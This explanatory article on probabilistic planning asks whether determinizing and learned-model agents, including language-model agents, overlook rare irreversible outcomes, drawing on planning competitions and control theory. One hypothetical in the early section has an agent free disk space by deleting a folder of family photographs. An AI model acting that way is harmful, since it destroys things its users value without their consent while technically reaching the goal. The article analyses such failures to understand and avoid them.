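# Planning on the expected result: do learned-model and language-model agents overlook rare irreversible outcomes?

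## Planning with one outcome per action

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to reach a goal from the current state. In its classical form, every action has exactly one result, so a plan is a list of steps. Most real actions are less reliable. A gripper drops a block, a tyre goes flat, or a server times out halfway through a request. A planner can consider everything that might happen, but the computation this requires grows quickly. Alternatively, it can plan as if each action had a single result and make a new plan when something else happens. This often works very well, but it fails when the original plan leaves out a result that no later plan can repair.

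Planning researchers closely studied the shortcut of planning with one outcome per action in the 2000s, and some newer systems appear to do something similar. Some reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward by trial and error, plan by using a learned model of their surroundings to simulate what happens next. Language-model agents call software tools in a loop and read the responses, and many try again when a call fails. Whether these agents also overlook rare irreversible outcomes depends on which outcome each one plans on, and the reason is easiest to see in the original planners.

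### Goals, policies and dead ends

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld use a version with finite sets of states and actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, a cost $C(s,a)$ for each action, and a set of goal states. Once the agent reaches a goal state, it stays there and incurs no further cost.

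A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. This makes it more than a list of steps, because it also covers the states that an agent reaches by bad luck. In the standard version of the problem the best policy has the lowest expected total cost, and that cost, $J$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$J(s)=\min_{a}\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big]$$

The cost of being in a state is the cost of the best available action plus the average cost of the states it may lead to, weighted by probability. Planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation because of this average, since each action can lead to several states, and each action taken from those states can lead to several more.

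A dead end is a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. Formally, $s$ is a dead end if $P^*(s)=0$, where $P^*(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the goal from $s$ under any policy. The standard theory assumes there are no dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues explain that a policy that may get stuck for good has an infinite expected cost, so if every policy may get stuck, expected cost can't be used to rank them.

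Kolobov and colleagues offer two ways round this. The first assigns failure a finite penalty. For example, someone who needs a risky flight connection to reach a concert stands to lose the price of the ticket, and can weigh that against the cost of a private jet. The second treats failure as infinitely bad, as for climbers on Everest. The best policy is then the one most likely to reach the goal, and cost matters only when choosing between policies that are equally likely to reach it.

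An irreversible outcome is a change that no available action can undo, whether or not the goal is still reachable. Entering a dead end is always irreversible, because if some action could lead back out, the goal would still be reachable. But not every irreversible outcome is a dead end. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a competition puzzle in which putting down a block may set off an explosion that destroys whatever lies underneath. Destroying the table is a dead end in the 2004 version but does not immediately lead to one in the 2006 version, though the table can't be restored in either. Whether an outcome is a dead end also depends on which actions are available. In one of the competition's driving problems, a flat tyre with no spare is a dead end, while in another the driver can phone for a spare but incurs a penalty.

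For software agents the gap between the two ideas is wide. Suppose an agent has the task of freeing disk space and deletes a folder of family photographs. It has reached its goal. Nothing in the MDP registers the loss unless somebody wrote the photographs into the goal or the costs, so a planner that avoids every dead end could still do this. (Plenty of irreversible outcomes are harmless, or are what the user wanted, such as sending an email.)

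### Determinization and FF-Replan

Determinization means replacing an action's several possible outcomes with outcomes that a planner treats as certain. The best-known program built on it is FF-Replan, which won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. It leaves the search to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. As Yoon and colleagues describe it, the program works like this:

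1. Convert the probabilistic problem into a deterministic one, once, before acting. Keep a record of which original action each deterministic action came from.
2. Start an empty table that will pair states with actions.
3. Look up the current state in the table. If it is missing, run FF from that state to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in the deterministic problem. Trace the states that the plan would pass through if every prediction held, and store each one with its action.
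4. Execute the stored action in the real environment and observe the state that results.
5. Go back to step 3, until the goal is reached or no plan exists.

The program makes no contingency plans. If the gripper drops a block, the resulting state is missing from the table, so the program calls FF again. Recovery takes only some computing time and an extra action or two, because a dropped block can be picked up.

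Replanning also depends on noticing an unexpected outcome. FF-Replan receives the full new state after every action. A language-model agent usually receives only a response. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the state without producing informative output. Nothing then prompts the agent to replan, even when a new plan would help.

Step 1 comes in two versions. Most-likely-outcome determinization, the version that won in 2004, keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. If a dead end lies behind a less probable outcome, it is missing from the problem that FF solves. The rule can also make a solvable problem look unsolvable. In one of the competition's travel problems, a journey finishes only when a "complete" action succeeds. Each attempt has a very small probability of success, so the traveller has to keep repeating it. Determinization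 keeps only the likeliest outcome, which is failure, so the action never achieves anything and FF finds no plan.

All-outcomes determinization turns every possible outcome into a separate action that the planner may choose as if it controlled chance. "Drive" becomes "drive and arrive" and "drive and get a flat tyre", and FF picks the one where the car arrives. The dead ends are back in the model, which gives a weak guarantee: the program selects an action only if that action begins some plan with a nonzero probability of reaching the goal. The program therefore stops acting once it is in a dead end, because no plan exists from there. But nothing steers it away beforehand, since a plan never has to include the bad outcome.

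Planning on a single outcome per action can be cautious if the right outcome is chosen. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, agree that keeping only the most likely outcome can hide the ones that lead to dead ends. But they also discuss a driving problem on a triangular road map where any move may cause a flat tyre and only some places have spares. A planner that assumes a flat tyre after every move finds the optimal policy on maps of every size. Choosing the right outcome takes some knowledge of where the danger lies, which Pineda and Zilberstein obtain by testing determinizations on small versions of a problem.

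### The climber

The smallest example of the trouble is Thiébaux and Little, in *Climber*, a problem file a few lines long. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen down, and there are people around who would certainly put it back up. Climbing down without the ladder takes one step and is fatal with probability 0.4. Calling for help takes one step, climbing down the ladder takes another, and both always work. The goal is to be on the ground and alive. (The story at the top of the file puts the odds of a fall at 50-50, but the code has 0.4.)

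So the choice is between one step with a 60% chance of success and two steps that are certain to succeed. Every action in the file requires the climber to be alive, so death is a dead end. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a blog post by treszkai, describes three determinizations that Little and Thiébaux considered. A planner that looks for the lowest-cost plan gets the following results with them.

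| Determinization | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of help, then ladder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone |
| All outcomes, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone |
| All outcomes, each costs $-\ln p$ | 0.51 | 0 | Call for help |

The most-likely-outcome version leaves out the fall because survival, at probability 0.6, is more likely. The all-outcomes version includes the fall as a separate action that no sensible plan would use, and the climb that ends in survival is still the shortest way down. Both planners therefore choose to climb, and the climber dies in 40% of cases. Replanning can't help after a fall because no further plan is possible.

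If the climb were fatal with probability 0.6, the most-likely-outcome planner would keep the fatal result, find that climbing alone never reaches the goal, and call for help. It accounts for a disaster only when that is the action's most likely outcome. The all-outcomes planner would climb even if the probability were 0.99, because it needs only one non-fatal outcome to plan on.

The third version works because of a property of logarithms. Suppose a plan relies on outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The chance that all of them happen is the product of these numbers, and

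$$-\ln(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-\ln p_i).$$

A planner that minimizes total cost can therefore find the plan most likely to go exactly as written, if each outcome's cost is the negative logarithm of its probability. An outcome that is certain costs $-\ln 1=0$. The outcome in which the climber survives the climb has probability 0.6, so it costs $-\ln 0.6\approx 0.51$. Calling for help and using the ladder has a total cost of 0, so the planner chooses this plan.

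This is the right answer in the climber problem because a fall leaves nothing more to be done, so the chance that the plan goes as written equals the chance of reaching the goal. In many other problems these two probabilities differ, and treszkai notes that even this version is then suboptimal. For example, a climber on a different roof might have two ways off. A jump works with probability 0.5 and is otherwise fatal. A phone call connects with probability 0.1 and then brings certain rescue, and the climber can redial indefinitely, so redialling eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the planner compares one successful call, at $-\ln 0.1\approx 2.30$, with one successful jump, at $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$, and chooses the jump because it has the lower value. The logarithm penalises a given probability of failure equally whether the failure is a missed call or a fatal fall.

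Suppose each action counts as one step and death carries a finite penalty of $D$ steps, as in the approach of Kolobov and colleagues. Climbing alone then averages $1+0.4D$ steps, while getting help takes 2, so getting help is better once $D$ exceeds 2.5. With a fatality probability of $p$, the threshold is $1/p$. At one in a thousand, the loss has to be worse than a thousand steps to justify one extra step of caution. A broken neck is easily that bad, but a lost email draft probably isn't. Whether a risk is worth avoiding therefore depends on how $p$ times $D$ compares with the extra steps needed to avoid it, not on $p$ alone.

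### Four kinds of nominal outcome

Jiménez, Coles and Smith describe FF-Replan as planning on the "nominal effect" of each action. More generally, a nominal outcome is the single result that a planner assumes for an action. Planners obtain one in at least four ways, each of which replaces the sum in the Bellman equation with something simpler.

| Nominal outcome | What replaces the sum |
|---|---|
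| Likeliest | $J$ of the most probable next state |
| Average | $J$ of the mean of the possible next states |
| Most favourable | The lowest $J$ among the possible next states |
| One sample | $J$ of a single next state drawn at random |

The winning version of FF-Replan plans with each action's most likely outcome. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a language model serves as the world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action. The model receives a description of the environment, a list of relevant facts and an instruction to be as accurate as possible. It returns one next observation, one reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. Requiring one accurate answer probably favors the typical outcome. The similarity to FF-Replan is only approximate, since language models usually generate text with some randomness.

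Some learned models predict numbers, such as positions or internal codes for images. If such a model is deterministic and trained to minimise squared error, its prediction tends towards the mean of the next states that followed similar situations in its data, so an agent that uses it plans on roughly the average outcome. That average may be a state that can't occur. If a robot passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its average path goes straight through the pillar. Rare disasters have little effect on the average. A fall with a probability of one in a hundred moves the prediction only a hundredth of the way towards the fall, which can easily be less than the model's ordinary error. Some recent planners avoid relying on a single prediction. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) keeps an existing world model fixed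 and trains a separate sampler, which supplies several possible futures for each candidate plan.

All-outcomes determinization is the pure case of planning on the most favourable outcome. Learned-model agents come close to it if they generate actions and results together and keep the imagined trajectory with the highest return, because that return may come more from lucky results than from good actions. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes a tool-calling agent that may have a similar bias. It simulates the responses to its tool calls and revises its plan until a simulation yields a viable plan or a stopping rule applies. If the simulated responses vary between attempts, stopping at the first success favours plans that happened to get favourable responses.

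Several recent language-model agents draw one sample of each action's outcome. *R-WoM* (2025) describes an agent that operates a computer. For each candidate action, the agent produces a rollout, an imagined course of events a few steps long, and estimates its reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Choosing the best of several single draws also favors actions that happened to get a lucky draw, so the categories overlap. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the agent can choose to consult a world model before acting, and gets back one predicted next state for the action it proposes.

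Sampling a single outcome gives a planner some protection against common disasters but almost none against rare ones. In the climber problem, the planner draws a safe landing with probability 0.6 and climbs; otherwise it draws a death and calls for help. If it then sticks to its plan, the climber dies in $0.6\times 0.4=24\%$ of cases instead of 40%. For a fatality probability $p$, the risk is $p(1-p)$, so when $p$ is 1%, sampling lowers the risk only to 0.99%.

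A rare outcome can also be missed either when the model assigns probabilities or when the agent samples from them. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines the prediction target as a full probability distribution over next observations, and contrasts this with earlier work on language-model agents, which typically generates the next observation in a single turn. Even if a model gives a sensible probability to "the command also deleted the backup", an agent that samples only once may never see that outcome. If the model gives it no probability, taking more samples will not help.

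Some agents have other checks against mistakes besides the predicted outcome. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes agents that use a world model to simulate candidate futures from agents that use it as a verifier, to screen or rewrite proposed actions. Many reinforcement-learning agents also have a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a state. If they learned it from real experience, it may reflect disasters that a single rollout leaves out. For any such agent, we therefore need to find out whether its way of choosing a nominal outcome hides a rare irreversible one, and whether that matters. The second question depends on how harmful the outcome would be, whether a safer action was available, and what else in the agent might have caught the problem.

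## The case for planning on the expected result and replanning

Planning on one outcome per action, a form of determinization, saves much computation. If each action can turn out in three ways, a single 20-step plan has $3^{20}$ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion. A planner that assumes one outcome per action has one history to check, and if one step in ten goes wrong, it will need to replan only about twice. Good MDP planners save work by merging histories that reach the same state, but Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that finding an optimal policy is still often intractable. Determinization can quickly produce a usable partial plan in problems where probabilistic planners are too slow.

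The extra computation may also bring little benefit. Recovering from a dropped block takes only a step or two, so even if the gripper drops one in four, precautions could save no more than half a step per pickup on average. A replanner spends extra steps on a surprise only when it happens. Defenders of the method can accept that dead ends exist and argue either that they are uncommon or that slower planners avoid them so poorly that the faster method still does better.

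### Two competitions

In the 2004 competition, a server simulated the environment. At each step, it sent the current state and the planner replied with an action, until the planner reached the goal or ran out of time. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem to complete 30 trials, so slow planners were at a disadvantage.

The version of FF-Replan entered in the competition planned on each action's most likely outcome. Yoon and colleagues report that it reached the goal in all 30 trials on 12 of the 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. It scored 0 on the other two, mainly because FF took too long to find a plan. In these block and box problems, a failed action leads to nothing worse than a dropped block or the wrong city.

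Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, and it succeeded in every trial on all 14. It was also faster. Their best guess is that a planner that can choose its outcomes can use a failed pickup as a shortcut, because it leaves the block on the table in one action instead of the usual two.

The other six problems are more revealing. The table gives successes out of 30.

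| 2004 problem | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tyres, no way to get help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tyres, driver can phone for a spare | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Travel with repeated "complete" actions | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Filing | 14 | 29 | 30 |

The two tyre problems are close to a controlled experiment, because the phone removes the dead end and little else differs. FF-Replan succeeded in 30 of 30 trials with the phone and 7 of 30 without it. The risk was avoidable, since one entrant reached the goal every time without the phone. On exploding blocks, FF-Replan's 3 and 5 successes were poor results but still the best. Every other planner scored 0, including those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

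FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran both versions on the competition's problems, 15 in each of nine domains. The official winner was FPG (factored policy gradient). The table shows the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

| 2006 domain | Dead ends | FF-Replan, all outcomes | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | No | 86 | 77 | 63 |
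| Elevators | No | 93 | 93 | 76 |
| Random | No | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Zeno (air travel) | No | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | Yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | Yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
| Tyres | Yes | 82 | 69 | 75 |

The all-outcomes version beat FPG in eight of the nine domains and came close in the ninth. This is the best evidence for the view, because the lead held in the five domains with dead ends, where the all-outcomes version averaged 62% and FPG averaged 50%. The most-likely-outcome version was slightly ahead of FPG in the domains without dead ends but averaged only 24% in the five with them. In Pitchcatch, for example, one of the useful actions has a big chance of killing the agent, so keeping only the most likely outcome may leave FF with no plan at all, as it did in the 2004 travel problem. The 2006 result therefore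 supports optimistic replanning much more than it supports planning on the typical outcome.

Replanning could also be wasteful. In successful Pitchcatch trials, the all-outcomes version took 588 actions on average, while FPG took 20.

Yoon and colleagues credit FF's speed for FF-Replan's success, and they say that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They don't conclude that chance is unimportant. The 2006 exploding-blocks problems were significantly easier than the 2004 one because allowing for the explosion mattered much less. Many of the 2006 tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seems to have been lucky on those that did. Yoon and colleagues suggest that future organisers use a replanner to help find problems on which replanning does badly.

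This explanation only partly weakens the case for replanning. If replanning works on most problems that people write without trying to defeat it, it may also work on most real tasks. But the competitions can't show whether it does, because their problems didn't come from real tasks.

### Replanning baselines in 2024

Replanning has remained competitive against newer planners. In *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (2024), Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner tested two replanners on 155 problems from 19 competition domains. GurobiPlan replaces random quantities with their means and gives the resulting deterministic problem to a commercial optimizer. JaxPlan simulates a course of events with sampled outcomes, computes how the total reward would change if each action changed slightly, and adjusts the actions accordingly. Both replan from the state they observe. A score of 1 means matching the best planner tested,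 and 0 means doing no better than acting randomly or doing nothing.

With five seconds per decision, JaxPlan matched or beat DiSProD, the winner of the 2023 competition, on all seven domains from that competition, which mix continuous and discrete quantities. In the competition itself, JaxPlan ran without replanning and failed to beat DiSProD. This is some evidence that replanning after each step helps, although Gimelfarb and colleagues also tuned JaxPlan's settings for each problem. They think JaxPlan does well where a corrective action can bring the planner back from a bad region to a good one.

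Dead ends remain a weakness. The comparison on the older, discrete domains was with PROST, a tree-search planner that won the 2011 and 2014 competitions. These are the scores at five seconds per decision for three domains in which Gimelfarb and colleagues point to dead ends:

| Domain | GurobiPlan | JaxPlan | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Triangle tyres | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
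| Academic advising | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Navigation's designers built it to lead most-likely-outcome determinization into dead ends. JaxPlan samples outcomes, but Gimelfarb and colleagues suspect that its samples can miss every one of a series of unlikely transitions into a dead end, even when at least one is likely to occur. A planner that ignores chance altogether can still win on Academic advising, however, because the difficulty there lies in working back through chains of course prerequisites, which suits GurobiPlan's optimizer. PROST uses a single-outcome determinization to set its initial estimates, so it isn't a pure alternative to determinization.

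GurobiPlan's best result was a score of 1.00 on Reservoir, a highly linear problem. Planning on the average also has its strongest theoretical support on linear problems.

### When noise adds only a constant

Suppose the state is a list of numbers $x$, the action is a list of numbers $u$, and the next state is

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices and $w_t$ is random noise. The noise averages zero, has a finite variance, and is independent from step to step. Each step costs $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, so the cost rises with the square of the distance from the target and with the square of the effort.

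Now suppose that the expected cost from the next step onwards has the form $J(x)=x^\top Px+c$. Let $m=Ax+Bu$ be the next state that a planner would predict if it ignored the noise. The true expected cost is

$$E[J(m+w)]=m^\top Pm+2m^\top P\,E[w]+E[w^\top Pw]+c=J(m)+E[w^\top Pw].$$

The middle term vanishes because $E[w]=0$, and the remaining noise term, $E[w^\top Pw]$, does not contain $u$. Noise therefore adds the same amount to the expected cost of every action, so the best action without noise is also the best with it. Under that action, the expected cost is again quadratic in $x$ plus a constant, so the same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the present.

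Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. McAllister and Rawlings (2022), in *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, describe the corresponding result for an endless task, where the optimal feedback rule is $u=Kx$ and $K$ does not depend on the distribution of the noise.

The result holds even for rare, very large shocks. Suppose $x$ is the error in a room's temperature and $P=3$. Noise of plus or minus 2 degrees at every step has a variance of 4, so it adds 12 to the expected cost per step. A jolt of plus or minus 200 degrees once in 10,000 steps has the same variance and also adds 12. In both cases, the planner should act as it would without the noise.

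A dead end breaks the assumption of linearity. In a linear system the action shifts the next state by $Bu$ whatever the current state is, so the heater works as well after a jolt of 200 degrees as before it. If the jolt destroys the heater, $u$ no longer has any effect, the cost is no longer quadratic, and the noise term no longer separates from the choice of action. The climber example also breaks the assumption that the noise is the same whatever the agent does, because only one of the climber's options carries any risk of a fall.

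### When the value of the average is the average value

Reinforcement learning has a similar result that doesn't require linear dynamics. *Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that describes each state $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$. An expectation model predicts the average of the next state's features. The average is much easier to learn than the whole distribution, because with $m$ features it is $m$ numbers, while the second moments alone take an $m\times m$ table.

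Suppose the value function is linear in the features, so that $v(s)=\theta^\top\phi(s)$ for some list of weights $\theta$. Then for an action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\theta^\top\phi(s')=\theta^\top\Big[\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\phi(s')\Big].$$

When the value function is linear, the average value of the possible next states equals the value of their average features. Planning with the average then loses nothing, however unlikely or bad some of the outcomes are. Wan and colleagues add that the two quantities are unlikely to be equal in general if the value function is not linear.

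A dead end can break this assumption, depending on the features. Suppose a robot is on a ledge, 1 metre from the edge. Its next step leaves it in place with probability 0.9 and slides it 5 metres sideways, over the edge, with probability 0.1. Staying on the ledge is worth 0 and falling is worth −100, so the average value is −10. If position is the only feature, the average outcome is a slide of half a metre, which leaves the robot on the ledge and seems to be worth 0. The assumption fails here because the value drops sharply at the edge, and no linear function of position can represent that drop.

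The agent computes the correct value if we add a feature that equals 1 when the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise. The feature's average is 0.1 and its weight is −100, so the value is −10. Wan and colleagues point out that linearity isn't very restrictive, because the features can be complicated functions of the state and the agent can learn them. An agent that plans on an average can therefore account for disasters, provided that its features represent them and it learns both the 0.1 and the −100.

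Wan and colleagues prove this for evaluating a fixed policy. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, extend it to choosing actions, and find that the agent must then plan with state values rather than action values. In their counterexample, an action leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In state 2, action A gives a reward of 0 and action B gives −5. In state 3 the rewards are reversed. An agent that sees which state it has reached can always get 0. But in the average of the two states, both actions seem to be worth −2.5, because averaging ignores the agent's ability to see the outcome and respond, which replanning depends on. The planner therefore underestimates its prospects, which is the opposite of the climber's error.

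The result also generally covers only one step of planning. Kudashkina and colleagues do not recommend rollouts of several steps with an expectation model, because the average state may not match any real observation. The equality would hold for a second step if the model itself were linear in the features, but linear models can be badly wrong. In a two-state example from Wan and colleagues, planning with the best linear model gives a value weight of 0.953, while learning from the real data gives 8.89. MuZero and many other agents with learned models look several steps ahead, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

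### Controllers that ignore disturbances

Model predictive control (MPC) is a form of replanning that engineers use for physical systems such as chemical plants. At every time step, the controller measures the state, finds the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first action, and starts again. Nominal MPC plans as if there were no disturbances. Pannocchia and co-authors (2011) write that most industrial applications of MPC ignore disturbances in their design, and *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (2018) attributes the popularity of nominal MPC to its simpler design and computation.

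The controller still sees what a disturbance has done when it next measures the state. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) credit this feedback with giving nominal MPC some margin of robustness. McAllister and Rawlings state a precise version in their 2022 paper. Under certain conditions on the costs and constraints there is some size $\delta>0$ such that, if no disturbance is larger than $\delta$,

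$$|x_k|\le\beta(|x_0|,k)+\gamma\big(\max_i|w_i|\big).$$

Here $|x_k|$ is the distance from the target after $k$ steps. The first term fades over time, and the second depends only on the largest disturbance so far, so small disturbances cause only small lasting errors. A disturbance that can put the system in a dead end must be larger than $\delta$, so the guarantee does not cover it. Some systems also have no such margin. Pannocchia and co-authors cite nonlinear examples in which arbitrarily small perturbations destroy stability.

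Equipment breakdowns and lost messages are not small. For these, McAllister and Rawlings (2021), in *Inherent Stochastic Robustness of Model Predictive Control to Large and Infrequent Disturbances*, limit how often a disturbance happens. Let $V(x)$ measure how far the system is from its target. In a step without a disturbance, the controller lowers $V$ by at least $\alpha(x)$. A large disturbance arrives with probability $\varepsilon$ and raises $V$ by at most $b_1\alpha(x)+b_2$. Averaging the two cases gives

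$$E[V(x_{t+1})]\le V(x_t)-(1-\varepsilon-b_1\varepsilon)\,\alpha(x_t)+b_2\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(1+b_1)$, the coefficient of $\alpha(x_t)$ is negative, and the system tends to recover between shocks. McAllister and Rawlings use this to prove that, for any confidence level below 100%, the state at each time step lies within a bound that depends on its starting point and on $\varepsilon$. The controller needs no information about the disturbances.

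Their example is a point on a line that the controller can move by at most 1 per step, while each shock pushes it 2 in the positive direction. Far out on the positive side, the point moves back by 1 in a step without a shock and out by 1 in a step with one, so the controller should cope as long as shocks arrive less than half the time. McAllister and Rawlings tested this by starting the point at 30 and running 1,000 trials for each of several values of $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.5, the distance that contained 95% of trials settled at a steady level. At 0.52 it kept growing. The example strongly supports replanning, because the method still works when nearly half of all steps go badly wrong.

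A dead end breaks the proof's assumption of recursive feasibility, which requires the controller's planning problem to still have a solution after any disturbance. A designer could drop the constraints so that the problem always has a solution, but the proof would still fail because no action in a dead end would lower $V$. Even a rare irrecoverable outcome matters, because the chance of having hit one grows with every step, while the effects of recoverable shocks fade. An agent with a 0.1% chance per step of falling off a cliff has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

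Knowing the probabilities doesn't always produce a better controller. McAllister and Rawlings (2022) compare nominal MPC with stochastic MPC, which is given the exact distribution of disturbances and minimises the expected cost over it. On a problem with two connected tanks of liquid, the stochastic controller had the lower expected cost but kept the system further from its target on average. It moved the system away from the target even when no disturbance occurred, because it lowered the level in the first tank to protect the level in the second.

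In another of their examples, the state has to stay within a limit, and the best path without disturbances runs right up to it. Nominal MPC takes that path, so a small disturbance can push the state over. The example only penalises this, but if the limit were a cliff edge, crossing it would be fatal. Stochastic MPC leaves a buffer. A controller that still optimises for the undisturbed future, but must choose plans that stay within the limit under every possible disturbance, also leaves one, and its performance was nearly identical to stochastic MPC's.

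This last controller may be the best answer to dead ends for someone who favours planning on the expected result. It keeps the simple prediction and adds hard constraints around the hazards. It needs no probabilities, but the designer has to know where the limit is and how large the disturbances can get.

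## The case that this planning is blind to irreversible outcomes

FF-Replan's success prompted suggestions that replanning might be enough for all planning under uncertainty. According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, Little and Thiébaux (2007) responded in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* by describing a class of problems, which they called "probabilistically interesting", on which a determinizing planner can do badly. The idea influenced the design of later competitions, so some of the later evidence against replanning comes from problems built to defeat it.

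### Three conditions

Suppose a program has to move a customer table from an old server to either of two new ones, and there is no backup. A transfer to server A works with probability 0.70, times out harmlessly with probability 0.29, and destroys the table with probability 0.01. A transfer to server B works with probability 0.30 and otherwise times out harmlessly. If the table is destroyed, the program can no longer reach its goal.

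This problem meets all three of Little and Thiébaux's conditions, which treszkai summarises in plain language:

1. More than one route leads from the start to the goal.
2. Where the routes divide, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes.
3. The agent can avoid a dead end, but not trivially. At some state on the way to the goal, one action is more likely than another to lead to the dead end, yet either action might still lead to the goal.

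If server A were the only server, every planner that found a plan would use it and run the same risk. Adding a second server wouldn't help if a load balancer picked between them at random, because the planner would have nothing to decide.

The third condition can fail in three ways. If a transfer can fail only by timing out, there is no dead end, and a replanner eventually gets the table across. If the old server's disk might fail before the program starts, there is a dead end, but no action makes it less likely. And if the only dangerous action is "delete the table", a planner easily avoids it because deletion can't lead to the goal. Server A is dangerous because it usually does lead to the goal, so a planner has a reason to choose it.

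treszkai calls the conditions necessary and sufficient for a determinizing planner to do worse than a probabilistic one. This seems too strong in both directions. The climber problem meets all three conditions, yet determinization with logarithmic costs solves it. And the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7% of trials on the 2006 air-travel problems, which have no dead ends.

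Determinization can also waste a lot of time even when nothing is irreversible. Pineda and Zilberstein tested it on a simulated racetrack, where the car sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. On three tracks, the all-outcomes version took between 103% and 127% more moves than the best policy. They explain that choosing not to accelerate has a small chance of accelerating the car in any direction, so the planner can build a whole route from these unlikely outcomes. The best single-outcome version took 9% more moves than the best policy on the small track and 49% more on the large one. The car still finishes in these tests, whereas under the third condition the loss is permanent.

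A replanner can also succeed when dead ends are possible. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), Lang and Toussaint simulated a robot arm that had learned rules for how blocks behave. One task was to reverse a tower of cubes, and a trial failed if a required cube fell off the table. After they edited the learned rules by hand to make clear which objects each rule applied to, all-outcomes FF-Replan succeeded in every trial with five or six cubes. Their own best planner, which weighs the probabilities of outcomes, succeeded in 82% of trials with five cubes and 56% with six, and most of its failures were fallen cubes. Weighing probabilities probably gave no advantage here because every way of reversing a tower involves much the same risky moves, so choosing a different plan could do little to reduce the risk.

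With the original learned rules, however, FF-Replan's success rate fell to 2% with five cubes and 0% with six. It also did badly at building towers. Under one learned rule, a ball put on a cube usually stays there but sometimes falls onto the table. FF-Replan could use this rule to try to put the ball on the table, although it would usually fail. Keeping only the most likely outcome didn't solve the problem, because the learner sometimes split the ordinary result into several variants that differed only in irrelevant details, so each had a low probability. Which outcome is most likely therefore depends partly on how a model divides up the possible outcomes.

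### The arithmetic of retrying

When a transfer times out, nothing has changed, so FF-Replan repeats the same action. Let $s$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds, $d$ the probability that it hits a dead end, and $r=1-s-d$ the probability that it changes nothing. The program succeeds on the first attempt with probability $s$, on the second with probability $rs$, on the third with probability $r^2s$, and so on. The total is

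$$s+rs+r^2s+\dots=\frac{s}{1-r}=\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

For server A this is $0.70/0.71$, or 98.6%. Retrying raises the chance of success from 70% to 98.6% and the chance of disaster only from 1% to 1.4%, so it looks well worth doing. Limiting the program to three attempts would lower the risk only slightly, to 1.37%, because most of the risk comes from the first attempt.

Suppose the program has 200 tables to move. The chance that all survive is $(0.70/0.71)^{200}$, or about 6%, so the chance of losing at least one is about 94%. The table below gives the same calculation for other values.

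| Success per attempt, $s$ | Dead end per attempt, $d$ | Dead end per task | At least one in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.4% | 94% |
| 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.14% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.014% | 2.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 9.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

People are most likely to misjudge the fourth row. Each attempt is no more dangerous than in the first row, but the action usually fails harmlessly, so the program makes many more attempts. The risk per task is $d/(s+d)$, which depends on the ratio of $d$ to $s$. A one-in-a-hundred hazard per attempt therefore makes a task much riskier when the action is unreliable than when it is reliable.

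The last column assumes the tasks are independent. If one hidden bug causes all the losses, they will tend to occur together, and the chance of losing at least one table will be lower. The expected number of losses with server A is about 2.8 either way.

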